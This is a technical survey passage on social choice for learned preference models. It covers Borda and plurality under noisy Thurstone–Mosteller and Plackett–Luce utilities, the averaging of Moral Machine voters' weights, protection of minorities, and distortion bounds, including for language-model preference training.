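Nguyen proves that, with independent and identically distributed noise of any continuous density on the real line, including Cauchy noise, a better item is more likely than a worse one to be the favourite from any menu that contains both. His proof also compares the two items at the same noise value. The result applies directly to plurality, and with menus of two it gives the right order for Borda. Reversing the sign of the noise extends it to veto, because the item least likely to be the favourite becomes the one most likely to come last. The exchange of draws also covers all the places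 between first and last.

With Cauchy noise and centres of 1, 0.5 and 0, the Borda scores are 1.226, 1.000 and 0.774. The exchange also shows why unequal variances cause problems. If a is nearly noiseless and b has a standard deviation of 10, b may well have a draw of 15 but a practically never does, so exchanging their draws turns a common event into one that almost never happens.

### Utilities from the exponential family

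Fioravanti and colleagues extend the theorem in a different direction, to utilities whose probability function has the form

p(u) = exp(η(μ)·T(u) − A(μ) + B(u)).

This is a one-parameter exponential family. The parameter μ describes the alternative, and η, T, A and B are fixed functions that all the alternatives share. When one takes the log ratio from the density inequality, each A and each B appears once on both sides and cancels. What remains is

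(η_a − η_b)(T(u1) − T(u2)),

where η_a is short for η(μa). If T never decreases, the second bracket is non-negative for u1 ≥ u2, and a dominates b when η_a ≥ η_b.

Both standard models fit this form. For TM, η is 2μ and T(u) is u, which gives 2(μa − μb)(u1 − u2) as before. For PL, η is e^(μ/γ) and T(u) is −e^(−u/γ). Fioravanti and colleagues also list the Poisson, gamma, binomial and negative binomial distributions. A Poisson variable with mean λ has η = ln λ and T(u) = u. If a has mean 3 and b has mean 2, perceived values of 4 for a and 1 for b are therefore 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as likely as 1 for a and 4 for b.

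The proof's step from u1 ≥ u2 to T(u1) ≥ T(u2) requires T to be nondecreasing, an extra condition on the family that the proof omits. For example, Gaussians with mean zero and different variances form an exponential family with T(u) = u². This T falls and then rises, so the sign of the log ratio depends on which values the voter perceives, and neither alternative dominates the other in general.

The list also includes some distributions that the formula doesn't cover. Binomials with a fixed success probability and a varying number of trials don't form an exponential family, because the range of possible values changes with the parameter. Negative binomials with a varying count parameter don't have the required form either. The density inequality still holds in both cases, because higher values are relatively more likely under the larger parameter.

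The gamma case shows that unequal variances aren't always a problem. Gamma utilities with a fixed shape have a standard deviation proportional to their mean, so the better alternative a is noisier than b but still dominates it. With a shape of 1, the utilities are exponential, and means of 3, 2 and 1 give the same pairwise probabilities as the 3:2:1 PL example (3/5, 3/4 and 2/3), and therefore the same Borda scores. The spread grows with the mean in a way that preserves the density inequality, which never holds for two Gaussians with different variances.

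### When utilities can tie

Several of these distributions are discrete, so a voter can perceive two alternatives as equally good. With Poisson utilities whose means are near 1, this happens about 31% of the time. A tie-breaking rule must then order the two alternatives, and that rule can make the theorem fail.

Suppose a's mean is very slightly above 1, b's mean is exactly 1, and b always wins ties. Each alternative has a strictly higher value about 34.6% of the time, and they tie the remaining 30.9%. So b beats a in about 65% of rankings, even though a is better. With only these two alternatives, Borda, plurality and Copeland all elect b. Even a clear difference in quality might not correct this. If a's mean is 1.1, a is strictly ahead 37.6% of the time and b wins the other 62.4%. Alternative a needs a mean of about 1.55 to win a majority.

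Noothigattu and colleagues allow ties in utility and break them by a fixed order of the alternatives. This is harmless in their models because the utilities are continuous. Fioravanti and colleagues rely on their Lemma 4.9 even for the discrete families, although its proof assumes continuous utilities. The latest version of their paper, revised in June 2023, still sorts utilities into a strict ranking without a rule for ties, so the discrete part of their result is incomplete as stated.

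Breaking ties at random, with every order of the tied alternatives equally likely, restores swap-dominance. In any descending list of perceived values, if a and b have the same value, exchanging them changes nothing. If their values differ, the density inequality favours a, and the tie-breaking probability is the same for both rankings because it depends only on the list. Adding up over all lists gives π(σ) ≥ π(σ′). In the example with means of 1.1 and 1, random tie-breaking ranks a above b in 52.6% of cases.

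The problem shrinks when the values are finely spread. With Poisson means near 100, ties occur only about 2.8% of the time, so if ties always went to b, it would win about 51.4% of comparisons with a marginally better a. Star ratings and other coarse scales are closer to the case with a mean of 1.

### A short checklist

Someone who wants to rely on Borda for learned preferences can make these checks, starting with the raw pairwise win rates.

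1. Whenever a beats b by a majority, check that a also does at least as well as b against every third option. Independent, identical noise of any shape passes this test, apart from sampling error. The examples with the noisy a and the correlated b and c both fail it. If every pair passes, Borda follows the majority order. Plurality may still go wrong, since the example with the nearly noiseless a passes too.

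2. Compare the fitted model's predictions with the observed win rates. Under TM, applying the inverse of Φ to a win rate gives the difference in utility, and the differences should add up. In the example with the noisy a, they are 0.01 for a over b and 6.36 for b over c, but only 0.10 for a over c. A small mismatch may just mean that the noise has a different shape.

3. If either check fails badly, estimate a spread for each option as well as a centre. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a whole distribution of scores per option. They tried this on chatbot data that mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and it detected the mixture. Pairwise rates among three options aren't enough to estimate Gaussian spreads, because there are three rates and four unknowns (two differences between centres and two ratios of spreads).

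4. Look for options that share most of their features, and allow their errors to be correlated.

5. Once the centres and spreads are reliable, choose the option with the highest centre directly. If only win rates are available and the noise seems roughly symmetric, Copeland is safer than Borda.

6. If perceived values come from a coarse scale, record the ties and break them at random, never by the order in which the options happen to be listed.

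## Merging many voters' learned models into one

The Borda guarantee applies to a single TM or PL model, but learning from people's choices produces a separate model for each person. Noothigattu and colleagues average all the voters' weights into one TM model, the summary model, before any dilemma arises. Borda elects the option that this model rates highest, but the voters' own rankings might have elected a different one.

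### Learning one voter's weights

In a voter's model, the mode utility μ = w·x has no constant term, because adding the same amount to every utility wouldn't change any ranking. Suppose that in her jth comparison the voter chose X_j over Z_j. Under TM, the probability of that choice is Φ(w·(X_j − Z_j)), so the log-likelihood of all her answers is

L(w) = the sum, over all her comparisons j, of log Φ(w·(X_j − Z_j)).

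Statisticians call this a probit model. The learning step looks for the w that makes L as large as possible.

If there is only one feature and the two options in every pair differ by one unit of it, the likelihood is highest when Φ(w) equals the fraction of the time the voter picks the option with more of the feature. This gives w ≈ 0.67 for a voter who does so 75% of the time and w ≈ 1.28 for one who does so 90% of the time.

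With 23 features a computer has to search for the maximum. The search is fast because L is concave, so a program that keeps increasing L can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. The Gaussian density is log-concave, and the cumulative distribution function of a log-concave density is also log-concave, so log Φ is concave. The weights enter each term only through the linear expression w·(X_j − Z_j), which preserves concavity, and a sum of concave functions is concave.

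Concavity doesn't guarantee a maximum, however. A typical Moral Machine visitor made about 14 comparisons. If the 14 difference vectors X_j − Z_j are linearly independent, which is quite possible with 23 features, some w agrees with every answer she gave. Scaling up that w makes all her answers more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising and no finite w maximises it. Software then has to stop early or penalise large weights, and the length of w depends on how it does so. Noothigattu and colleagues don't describe such a step. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) later reanalyses the Moral Machine data with a penalty and pools the answers from each country, so that each fit uses at least 1,000 responses.

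### What the average weights match

The summary model's weights are the plain average of the voters' weights,

w̄ = (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_N)/N.

Since w̄·x is the average of the voters' values w_i·x, the option with the highest w̄·x has the highest average mode utility. This is the usual meaning of "best" for a population of voters, provided that utilities are comparable between people. The 2017 method only assumes that they are. Because the noise has the same variance for everyone, more consistent voters get larger weights, so the 90% voter above has almost twice the influence of the 75% voter. The 90% voter may care more about the feature or may just answer more carefully, and the comparisons can't show which.

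One remedy is to rescale each person's weights before averaging. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, do this for heart transplants. They asked each participant about 40 questions comparing the overall results of allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery. They then averaged the rescaled weights into one utility and searched for a policy that does well by it. Their policy achieved 95% of the best result possible in hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Both figures are measured by the averaged utility, so they depend on the rescaling.

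The method of rescaling also affects the compromise between voters, even though it leaves each person's own ranking unchanged. Suppose one person cares only about the first of two goals, and another cares equally about both. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the weights are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the first goal gets 3 times the weight of the second in the average. If each weight vector must have length 1, the second person's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and the first goal gets only about 2.4 times the weight of the second. Under both methods, someone who answered almost at random has as much influence as someone with firm views.

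### Proposition 5.1 and the mean profile

Noothigattu and colleagues originally wanted a summary model whose ranking probabilities were as close as possible to the mean profile, in which every voter's model counts equally. But TM profiles have no explicit formula, and the team saw no straightforward way to find the weights that come closest, so they matched the average utility instead.

Proposition 5.1 says in what sense averaging is the best match. Take any alternative x, let every voter independently draw a perceived utility for it from her own model, and average the N draws. This average is Gaussian, with centre w̄·x and variance 1/(2N). A summary model with weights w gives x a Gaussian utility with centre w·x and variance 1/2. According to the proposition, w = w̄ minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first distribution to the second, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution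 approximates another. The proof is short. When one writes out the divergence, w appears only in the term

(w̄·x − w·x)²,

which is zero at w = w̄ for every x.

The minimum divergence isn't zero, though, because averaging over 1.3 million people removes nearly all the noise, while the summary model keeps the noise of a single voter. For N voters, the minimum is (ln N − 1 + 1/N)/2, which is zero for one voter but about 6.5 for the Moral Machine population. This doesn't affect the winner, which depends only on the centres.

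What does matter is that the proposition deals with one alternative at a time. A ranking depends on how the same voter rates several alternatives, and that information is lost when each alternative's utility is averaged separately. Suppose there are three voters and two alternatives. For the first voter, μa − μb is 3, and for the other two it is −1. The average difference is 1/3, so the summary model ranks a above b with probability Φ(1/3) = 0.63 and elects a. In the mean profile, a is above b with probability

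(Φ(3) + Φ(−1) + Φ(−1))/3 = (0.999 + 0.159 + 0.159)/3 = 0.44,

so a Borda count of the voters' rankings elects b. The summary has the right average utilities for both alternatives and still reverses the result of the vote.

A richer summary could preserve some of the disagreement by sorting the voters into a few groups and keeping one TM model for each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect such a mixture to be more accurate, but their theory doesn't cover it, and they leave open how to aggregate it. Aggregation is difficult because swap-dominance may no longer put the alternatives in order. Suppose options a, b and c contain a lot, some and none of a single feature, and 55% of voters strongly want more of the feature while 45% strongly want less. Although a TM model describes each group well, the mixture of the two isn't a TM model. Nearly all the rankings are abc or cba, which is almost exactly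 the profile from Marden's notes in which neither a nor b swap-dominates the other.

### The 2017 experiments

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. Each voter had ten weights, drawn from Gaussians with variance 1 whose means were the same for all voters. The target in each test was the Borda winner among five alternatives, computed from the mean profile of the voters' true models. Since this profile has no formula, they estimated it by sampling rankings.

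The learning test measured how often models learned from noisy comparisons led to the same Borda winner as the true models. With 20 voters, the winners matched in 84.3% of cases after 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% after 100. The summarisation test used the true weights and measured how often the option with the highest w̄·x was the Borda winner on the mean profile. Agreement rose to 93.9% as the number of voters increased. An appendix repeats the tests with one setting changed at a time.

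| Setting | Learning, 30 comparisons | Learning, 100 comparisons | Summarisation, many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 alternatives, 10 features, 20 voters for learning | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| 40 voters for learning | 89.3% | 94.9% | unchanged |
| 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

The row with 20 features is closest to the Moral Machine data, which has 23 features but fewer than 15 comparisons per voter, compared with 30 in the first column. However, Moral Machine has over a million voters, and doubling the number of voters raised the first figure by five points, presumably because independent errors partly cancel. Errors that many voters share don't cancel.

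The simulated population also suits averaging rather well, because everyone's weights scatter evenly around one centre. With very many such voters, the mean profile ranks x above y with probability

Φ(w̄·d / √(1 + |d|²)),

where d is the difference between their feature vectors and |d| is its length. This is above one half exactly when w̄·x is larger than w̄·y, so the summary model agrees with the majority on every pair. It can still disagree with Borda, because the denominator varies from pair to pair, much as it does when some alternatives are noisier than others. A population with two opposed camps would be a harder test, and the simulations didn't include one.

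For the Moral Machine data, the researchers fitted a TM model for each of the 1.3 million voters and averaged the weights. They couldn't repeat the learning test, because nobody knows which option the real voters would choose together, so they tested only how well the averaged model summarized the individual ones. They repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's learned model, which gave them a sample of the mean profile. They then compared the sample's Borda winner with the option that the averaged model rated highest. Across 3,000 test instances, the two agreed 98.2% of the time with two alternatives, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1% with ten.

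These percentages measure how often two procedures agree when both start from the same learned weights. Merging the models changed few decisions, about one in 55 with two alternatives and one in 20 with ten. But if the weights misrepresent the voters, both procedures can pick the same wrong alternative. The percentages don't measure how often either procedure picks what the voters would have chosen, or what is morally right.

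### Whether the weights capture what people value

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that Moral Machine visitors may be poorly informed or may answer too quickly, though they expect much of this noise to cancel out. To address the shortage of comparisons, they point to later work by Kim and colleagues, which assumes that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that millions of other people's answers help to estimate each voter's model. This improved predictions on the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen people with a stake in the charity's work took part, many of them answering up to 100 questions, and the learned models predicted their comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy.

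More data wouldn't settle which features to include. The Moral Machine features include gender and profession, which many people would say should not affect who survives. They leave out the probability and severity of injuries, so the model treats every outcome as certain death. Noothigattu and colleagues raise both points themselves. They also chose linear utilities partly for convenience, and a richer form would need new methods for learning and merging.

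*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, found that participants' decision processes varied in ways the usual models don't capture. It concludes that aggregated preferences can't represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate, and suggests combining discussion-based interviews with citizens' assemblies.

The question format may be part of the problem. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced choices between two options can miss important elements of a person's values, and proposes a model that allows for conflict and indifference. In the 2017 method, someone torn between two strong principles may answer inconsistently, and so may someone who doesn't care. Both would get small weights and have little influence on the average, although the first cares a great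 deal.

A philosophical objection applies even if the weights are perfect. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that people's preferences are facts about people, and that inferring what is right from them commits the naturalistic fallacy. Averaging the preferences only produces another fact. There is no fallacy if the result is meant to summarise what a culture prefers, but the designer of a "moral machine" presumably wants more. Maximising the total of the learned "utilities" doesn't make an option right either, because people may choose out of desire or prejudice, so these utilities needn't measure anyone's welfare. The 2017 proposal is more modest than the objection suggests, since it offers society's view as a fallback where agreed principles are missing and leaves room to add legal and ethical rules later.

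### How much influence a minority has

The most direct criticism of averaging concerns fairness between groups. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population with a majority and a minority. The members of each group share a weight vector of length 1, and the alternatives are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two groups then disagree about a random pair of alternatives with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors in radians.

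If the minority is a share α of the population, the averaged vector makes an angle φ with the majority's vector, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ).

The minority wins a fraction φ/θ of the disputed pairs. The next table gives this fraction for two sizes of minority.

| Angle between the groups | Minority of 30% wins | Minority of 45% wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 28% | 44% |
| 90° | 26% | 44% |
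| 120° | 21% | 42% |
| 150° | 13% | 36% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and the shortfall increases with the disagreement. When the vectors are nearly opposite, they mostly cancel, and the remainder points in the majority's direction. With two alternatives, an ordinary vote on each dispute would be worse for the minority, because it would lose every one. The complaint is that averaging doesn't give each group its proportional share, even though a system that makes thousands of decisions could.

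Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens if groups can misreport their weights. A pure equilibrium is a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. In any such equilibrium the majority wins every dispute, because it can always choose a report that makes the average equal its own true vector. With a minority of 30%, a pure equilibrium exists only if the angle is below about 155°. Misreporting is less of a worry for Moral Machine itself, where visitors answered questions and couldn't submit weights, but it would matter if people knew that their answers would control real cars.

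Fixing every vector at length 1 is important to these results. In the 2017 method the lengths vary, so a minority with large weights can outvote the majority, as the first voter did in the three-voter example. Averaging can therefore err in either direction, depending on how the weights are scaled.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives to averaging. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to misreport in their setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person gives each group its proportional share of decisions on average and gives no one a reason to lie, but the result depends heavily on who is chosen and ignores everyone else's weights.

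Baharav and colleagues get proportional results with one fixed set of weights by using the angular mean, the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. For two groups that aren't exactly opposed, the angular mean makes an angle of αθ with the majority's vector, so the minority wins exactly a share α of the disputes. For any number of groups, they prove that each group agrees with the resulting rankings on at least its population share of all pairs, again for alternatives spread evenly in all directions. With the ordinary average, a minority can agree with none of the rankings.

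The choice between the ordinary and angular means hardly matters on the Moral Machine data, at least when merging countries. Baharav and colleagues fitted one weight vector for each of 137 countries. The average angle between two countries' vectors was 21°, and the two means were only 0.03° apart. Under either mean, even the worst-off country agreed with about 81% of the pairwise rankings. But each country's vector already pools its residents' answers, so these results are little evidence of how much individuals disagree.

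To create more disagreement, they kept only two of the features, the numbers of large women and male executives. The average angle between countries rose to 80°. Under the ordinary average, the worst-off country agreed with only about 0.3% of pairs, less than half of its proportional share of 1/137 (about 0.7%). The angular mean met the requirement, but the worst-off country still agreed with only about 1.4% of pairs, because a proportional share guarantees very little when there are many small groups.

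Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, instead protect minorities through vetoes. They ask which options society should accept at all. Under one of their rules, a group with a share s of the voters can block an option if all members disapprove of it and all prefer the same set of other options to it, where this set makes up more than 1 − s of the total. For a group of 30%, the set must contain more than 70% of the options. The group can then block the option however much everyone else likes it. The rule returns a set of acceptable options, so a car would still need another method to choose among them.

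## Running Borda when voters differ

A system with a modest number of voters can keep each voter's model and run Borda on the mean profile each time a decision comes up, instead of merging the models in advance.

Suppose every voter follows a PL model, but with her own utilities. The mean profile is then a mixture of PL models and usually isn't a PL profile, so the single-model theorem no longer applies. "Best" now means the alternative with the highest average utility.

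### When everyone agrees about two alternatives

If every voter values a at least as highly as b, then a swap-dominates b in the mean profile, even if the voters disagree about everything else and have different noise scales. This is because a swap-dominates b in each voter's own profile, and averaging preserves the inequality for every swap pair.

If some of the voters strictly prefer a to b, every swap pair is strict, so Borda, plurality and every other non-constant positional rule rank a above b. A third alternative may still win, though.

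A higher average utility isn't enough. Suppose that 60% of voters favour a by 3 and 40% favour b by 10, with a noise scale of 1. A voter in the larger group picks a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−3)) = 0.953, and a voter in the smaller group almost never does. In the mean profile, a beats b with probability

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.572.

But b's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. Borda elects a, while the summary model elects b because it averages the utilities first. With only two alternatives, swap-dominance is the same as winning at least half of the comparisons, so a also swap-dominates b in the mean profile.

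Borda and average utility disagree because the logistic curve flattens out. A voter who favours b by 10 already picks it almost every time, so favouring it by 20 hardly changes her votes. If the whole smaller group felt that strongly, b's lead in average utility would grow from 2.2 to 6.2, while a's share of the comparisons would fall only from 57.156% to 57.154%. The larger group is on a steeper part of the curve. If its members favoured a by less than about 1.61 instead of 3, they would pick b often enough for b to win.

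Whether a or b is the right winner depends on how much one trusts the number 10. A gap that large may reflect strong feelings, or just very consistent answers, as with the 90% voter in the previous section. Borda limits the damage from a mistaken scale because no voter can contribute more than one full vote to a pair. The same limit prevents it from responding to a minority whose feelings really are intense.

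### What the comparisons can't reveal

A better voting rule wouldn't necessarily help. In a second population where everyone favours a by 0.288, a again wins 57.2% of comparisons. If each voter makes only one comparison, the two populations produce data that look the same, even though b is best in the first and a is best in the second.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this ambiguity to derive a limit on every voting rule. They also point out that the problem would disappear if we collected many answers to every question from one voter, since the alternatives' win rates in her answers would reveal her utilities up to a constant.

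However, a few repeats aren't enough to rank alternatives by average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs pairs of populations that give the same distribution of answers when each sampled voter repeats a comparison d times, but whose average utilities rank the alternatives in opposite orders. If p is a voter's probability of picking a, then d repeats reveal only the population averages of p, p², ..., p^d. These averages don't determine the average utility gap, which is the average of ln(p/(1 − p)).

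The 2017 method does not need repeats because it assumes that utility is linear in the features, so a voter's answers to different questions all help to estimate the same weights. If this assumption is wrong, the estimated averages can be wrong too.

### Vote splitting under plurality

With three or more alternatives, Borda largely avoids a problem that plurality has. From here on, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β = 1/γ, where γ is the noise level.

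Suppose β is 10 and there are two similar alternatives, a1 and a2, and a very different one, c. Sixty percent of the voters value a1, a2 and c at 1, 0.95 and 0. The other 40% value them at 0.2, 0.2 and 1.

| Alternative | Average utility | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.68 | 0.374 | 1.174 |
| a2 | 0.65 | 0.227 | 1.027 |
| c | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.800 |

Plurality elects c, the worst of the three. The larger group splits its votes because it likes a1 only slightly more than a2, ranking a1 first 62% of the time and a2 first 38%. Nearly all of the smaller group's first-place votes go to c. Without a2, a1 would beat c by 60% to 40%.

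Borda elects a1 because a voter who puts a2 first usually puts a1 second, which still earns a1 a point. Even a small reward for second place is enough, since if first, second and third place earn 1, t and 0 points, a1 wins whenever t is above about 0.06.

No voter in this example prefers a2 to a1, so a1 swap-dominates a2, and both rules put a1 ahead of a2. Neither a1 nor c dominates the other, and plurality ranks these two in the wrong order.

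Borda can also do worse than plurality. This happens, for example, when β is still 10 and 51% of voters value a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and 0, while the other 49% value them at 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The average utilities are 0.51 for a, 0.451 for b and 0.098 for c. Plurality elects a, with 51% of the first places. Borda elects b, by 1.42 to 1.08, because nearly everyone ranks b above c. The loss in average utility is only 0.059 here, but this example doesn't show how large it can get.

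### Distortion

The distortion of a voting rule measures how far its winner can fall short of the best alternative, meaning the one with the highest average utility. It is the largest possible ratio, over all populations, of the best alternative's average utility to the winner's. For a rule that uses chance, the denominator is the winner's expected average utility. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always elects the best alternative, and a distortion of 4 that the winner always provides at least a quarter of the best average utility.

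Alipour and Goyal study this measure for voters who follow PL models with a common β and utilities between 0 and 1, in the limit of infinitely many voters. They prove that Borda's distortion is at most

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

whatever the number of alternatives. For large β this is very close to β itself.

Gölz and colleagues had earlier proved an upper bound for Borda of

[(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))]²,

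which grows with the square of β. They also found a lower bound for Borda that approaches β when β is large. For any rule at all, they showed that the distortion can be at least half of Alipour and Goyal's expression, if each voter makes only one comparison and there are many alternatives. With more comparisons per voter, this last limit still applies to every rule that gives an alternative a chance of at most 1/m when it loses to each of the others by a majority.

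| β | Limit for any rule | Borda, lower bound | Borda, earlier upper bound | Borda, 2026 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The 2026 bound improves on the 2025 bound only when β is above about 3.8. For noisier voters, the 2025 bound is much tighter and nearly meets the lower bound. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value of β, at which a voter picks her least favourite alternative over her favourite 1% of the time. Borda's winner then has at least 21% of the best possible average utility. This guarantee is weak for an actual decision, but it holds for every population, including unlikely ones.

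The example with 60% and 40% of voters fits this setting if one divides its utilities by 10 and sets β to 10. The larger group then values a at 0.3 and b at 0, and the smaller group a at 0 and b at 1. The average utilities are 0.18 for a and 0.40 for b, so electing a gives a ratio of 2.2.

The bounds get worse as voters become more accurate because noise carries information about intensity. A voter who slightly prefers a to b sometimes picks b, while one who strongly prefers a hardly ever does. Without noise, both always pick a. In the classical version of the problem, where voters rank without error and each voter's utilities add up to 1, Borda's distortion is unbounded, while plurality's grows in proportion to m², the best possible rate for a rule that doesn't use chance. Alipour and Goyal's main point is that noise reverses this ranking of the two rules.

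They also acknowledge a weakness in distortion as a measure. It is a ratio, so it depends on where zero utility is set, while voters in the model respond to differences between utilities. If everyone values x at 0 and y at 0.01, y is infinitely better by the ratio, yet with β at 10 a voter picks x 47.5% of the time. Large distortions often come from populations in which most utilities are close to zero.

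### Why Borda's loss has a limit

Alipour and Goyal's proof relies on two properties of the logistic curve. Let τ = (1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β)), which lies between 0 and 1.

- The slope of the curve never exceeds β/4, as noted earlier, so raising an alternative's utility by u raises its chance of winning a comparison by at most βu/4.
- For differences between 0 and 1, the curve lies on or above the straight line joining its end points. A voter who prefers x to y by u therefore picks x with probability at least 1/2 + τu/2.

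Let W be the Borda winner and B the best alternative, with average utilities U_W and U_B. If W beats B at least half the time, the two properties together give

0 ≤ βU_W/4 − τU_B/2,

so U_B/U_W is at most β/(2τ). This is the case with two alternatives, where Borda meets the limit for any rule.

The harder case is when W loses to B but makes up for it against the others. Compare both of them with an imaginary alternative that every voter values at 0, and let z_j be the imaginary alternative's win rate against a third alternative j. Then

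- W's win rate against j is at most z_j + βU_W/4, by the limit on the slope;
- B's win rate against j is at least z_j + τ(U_B − U_j)/2.

The bound for B holds whether a voter prefers B or j. A voter who prefers B to j picks the imaginary alternative over j at most half the time, and picks B over j at least as often as the straight line requires. For a voter who prefers j to B, the utility gap is negative, but B still does at least as well as the imaginary alternative.

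Since W has the highest Borda score but loses to B directly, it must do at least as well as B against the third alternatives on average. Let Ū be the mean of their average utilities. When one subtracts the bound for B from the bound for W, the terms z_j cancel, which leaves

βU_W/4 ≥ τ(U_B − Ū)/2.

W must also win at least half of its comparisons with the third alternatives, because its Borda score is at least the average score and it got less than half a point from B. The imaginary alternative wins at most 1/2 − τU_j/2 of the time against j, so W can reach one half only if

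βU_W/4 ≥ τŪ/2.

Adding the two inequalities removes Ū and gives βU_W/2 ≥ τU_B/2. Hence U_B/U_W is at most β/τ, which is the bound. (Alipour and Goyal finish by separating the cases where Ū is above and below half of U_B. One line of their version has a stray factor of 1/2, but the bound is correct.)

The bound does not depend on the number of alternatives, because every step averages over the third alternatives. The cancellation also explains why this bound is better than the earlier one. Gölz and colleagues replaced the win rates of W and B against third alternatives with separate straight-line estimates, so their bound includes the error from curvature twice.

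### A population where Borda does badly

The lower bound comes from a population in which the contests that most affect the Borda score are not the ones that reveal the best alternative. A simplified version of the construction by Gölz and colleagues, with β at 10, has one alternative a, one alternative c, and 20 identical copies of b.

| Share of voters | a | Each copy of b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
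| 5% | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Average utility | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.011 |

Most voters hardly care about the outcome but lean very slightly towards c, so c beats each copy of b 50.2% of the time, while a beats each copy 49.99% of the time. In the direct contest, a beats c 52% of the time. But c's small advantage over a against each of the twenty copies of b adds up to more than its loss in the direct contest. Alternative c therefore wins, even though a has more than seven times its average utility. The Borda scores are 10.522 for c, 10.518 for a and 10.498 for each copy of b.

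Gölz and colleagues use comparisons in which some alternatives appear more often than others, so they can give b more weight without copying it. Alipour and Goyal explain that adding copies of b has the same effect when voters submit full rankings. A designer can therefore get somewhat better results by removing near-duplicates from the options before computing Borda scores.

The Copeland rule depends only on who wins each contest, not on how often the contest comes up. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound on distortion for Copeland as for Borda, and a lower bound that also approaches β, so neither rule is clearly safer by this measure. Any deterministic rule that uses only the pairwise margins, rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large.

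Maximal lotteries, a rule that chooses the winner by lottery, reaches the limit in the first column of the earlier table. It sets the probabilities so that no other alternative beats the lottery's pick more than half the time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) adds that this guarantee applies to the population as a whole but not to subgroups.

Gölz and colleagues studied language models, where fitting one scoring function to many people's comparisons amounts to ranking answers by Borda score. Developers usually also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, and the guarantee can then fail. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer c that the original model almost never gives. Most people value c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. If the minority has the right size, b beats c slightly more often than a does,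 so the scoring function rates b above a. The constraint rules out moving to c, so training moves the model to b instead of a. The ratio of a's average utility to b's can then grow exponentially with β.

### How bad plurality can get

In Alipour and Goyal's population for plurality, voters choose among one alternative, W, and m − 1 equally good rivals. A small group values W at 1 and each rival at 0, and everyone else values W at 0 and each rival at 1.

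Take 100 alternatives with β at 5, and let the small group be 2% of the voters. A member ranks W first with probability

e^5/(e^5 + 99) = 0.60,

so W gets about 1.2% of all first places. The other 98% of voters have no reason to prefer one rival to another, and they spread their first places over all 99. Each rival gets just under 1.0%, so plurality elects W. Its average utility is 0.02, compared with 0.98 for every rival, a ratio of 49. Under Borda, W would finish last by a wide margin, and with β at 5 Borda's ratio can never exceed 5.07 in any population.

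In general, for at least four alternatives and β of at least ln 4, plurality's distortion is no less than roughly

min(e^β, m)/2 − 1.

The smaller of the two numbers matters because W needs loyal supporters as well as divided opponents. Adding rivals splits the opposing vote more, but each one also gives W's supporters another chance to rank something else first by mistake. Once m passes e^β, they do so more than half the time, and further rivals no longer help W. Plurality's distortion is at most e^(2β)/β however many alternatives there are, but at β = 5 this bound is already over 4,000.

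Following one randomly chosen voter, as in the previous section, has a similar problem. Suppose each of m − 1 equally large groups values its own favourite at 1, a common compromise at 0.9 and everything else at 0. When β is large, a random voter nearly always picks her group's favourite, which is worth 1/(m − 1) on average, while the compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone.

### Errors in the predicted votes

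This section has so far assumed that the system knows each voter's model exactly, but in practice it has only predictions. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) asks which voting rules give the same result on predicted rankings as on the voters' true rankings.

Unlike the guarantees above, this one doesn't involve utilities. It shows that prediction errors are unlikely to change the result, but not that the winner is the best alternative. In the example with 60% and 40% of voters, Borda would pass this test by electing a from both the true and the predicted votes, although b has the higher average utility.

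The question came from the food donation project, which has few voters and doesn't need instant decisions. Its system therefore predicts each voter's ranking separately instead of using a summary model, and the choice of voting rule matters again.

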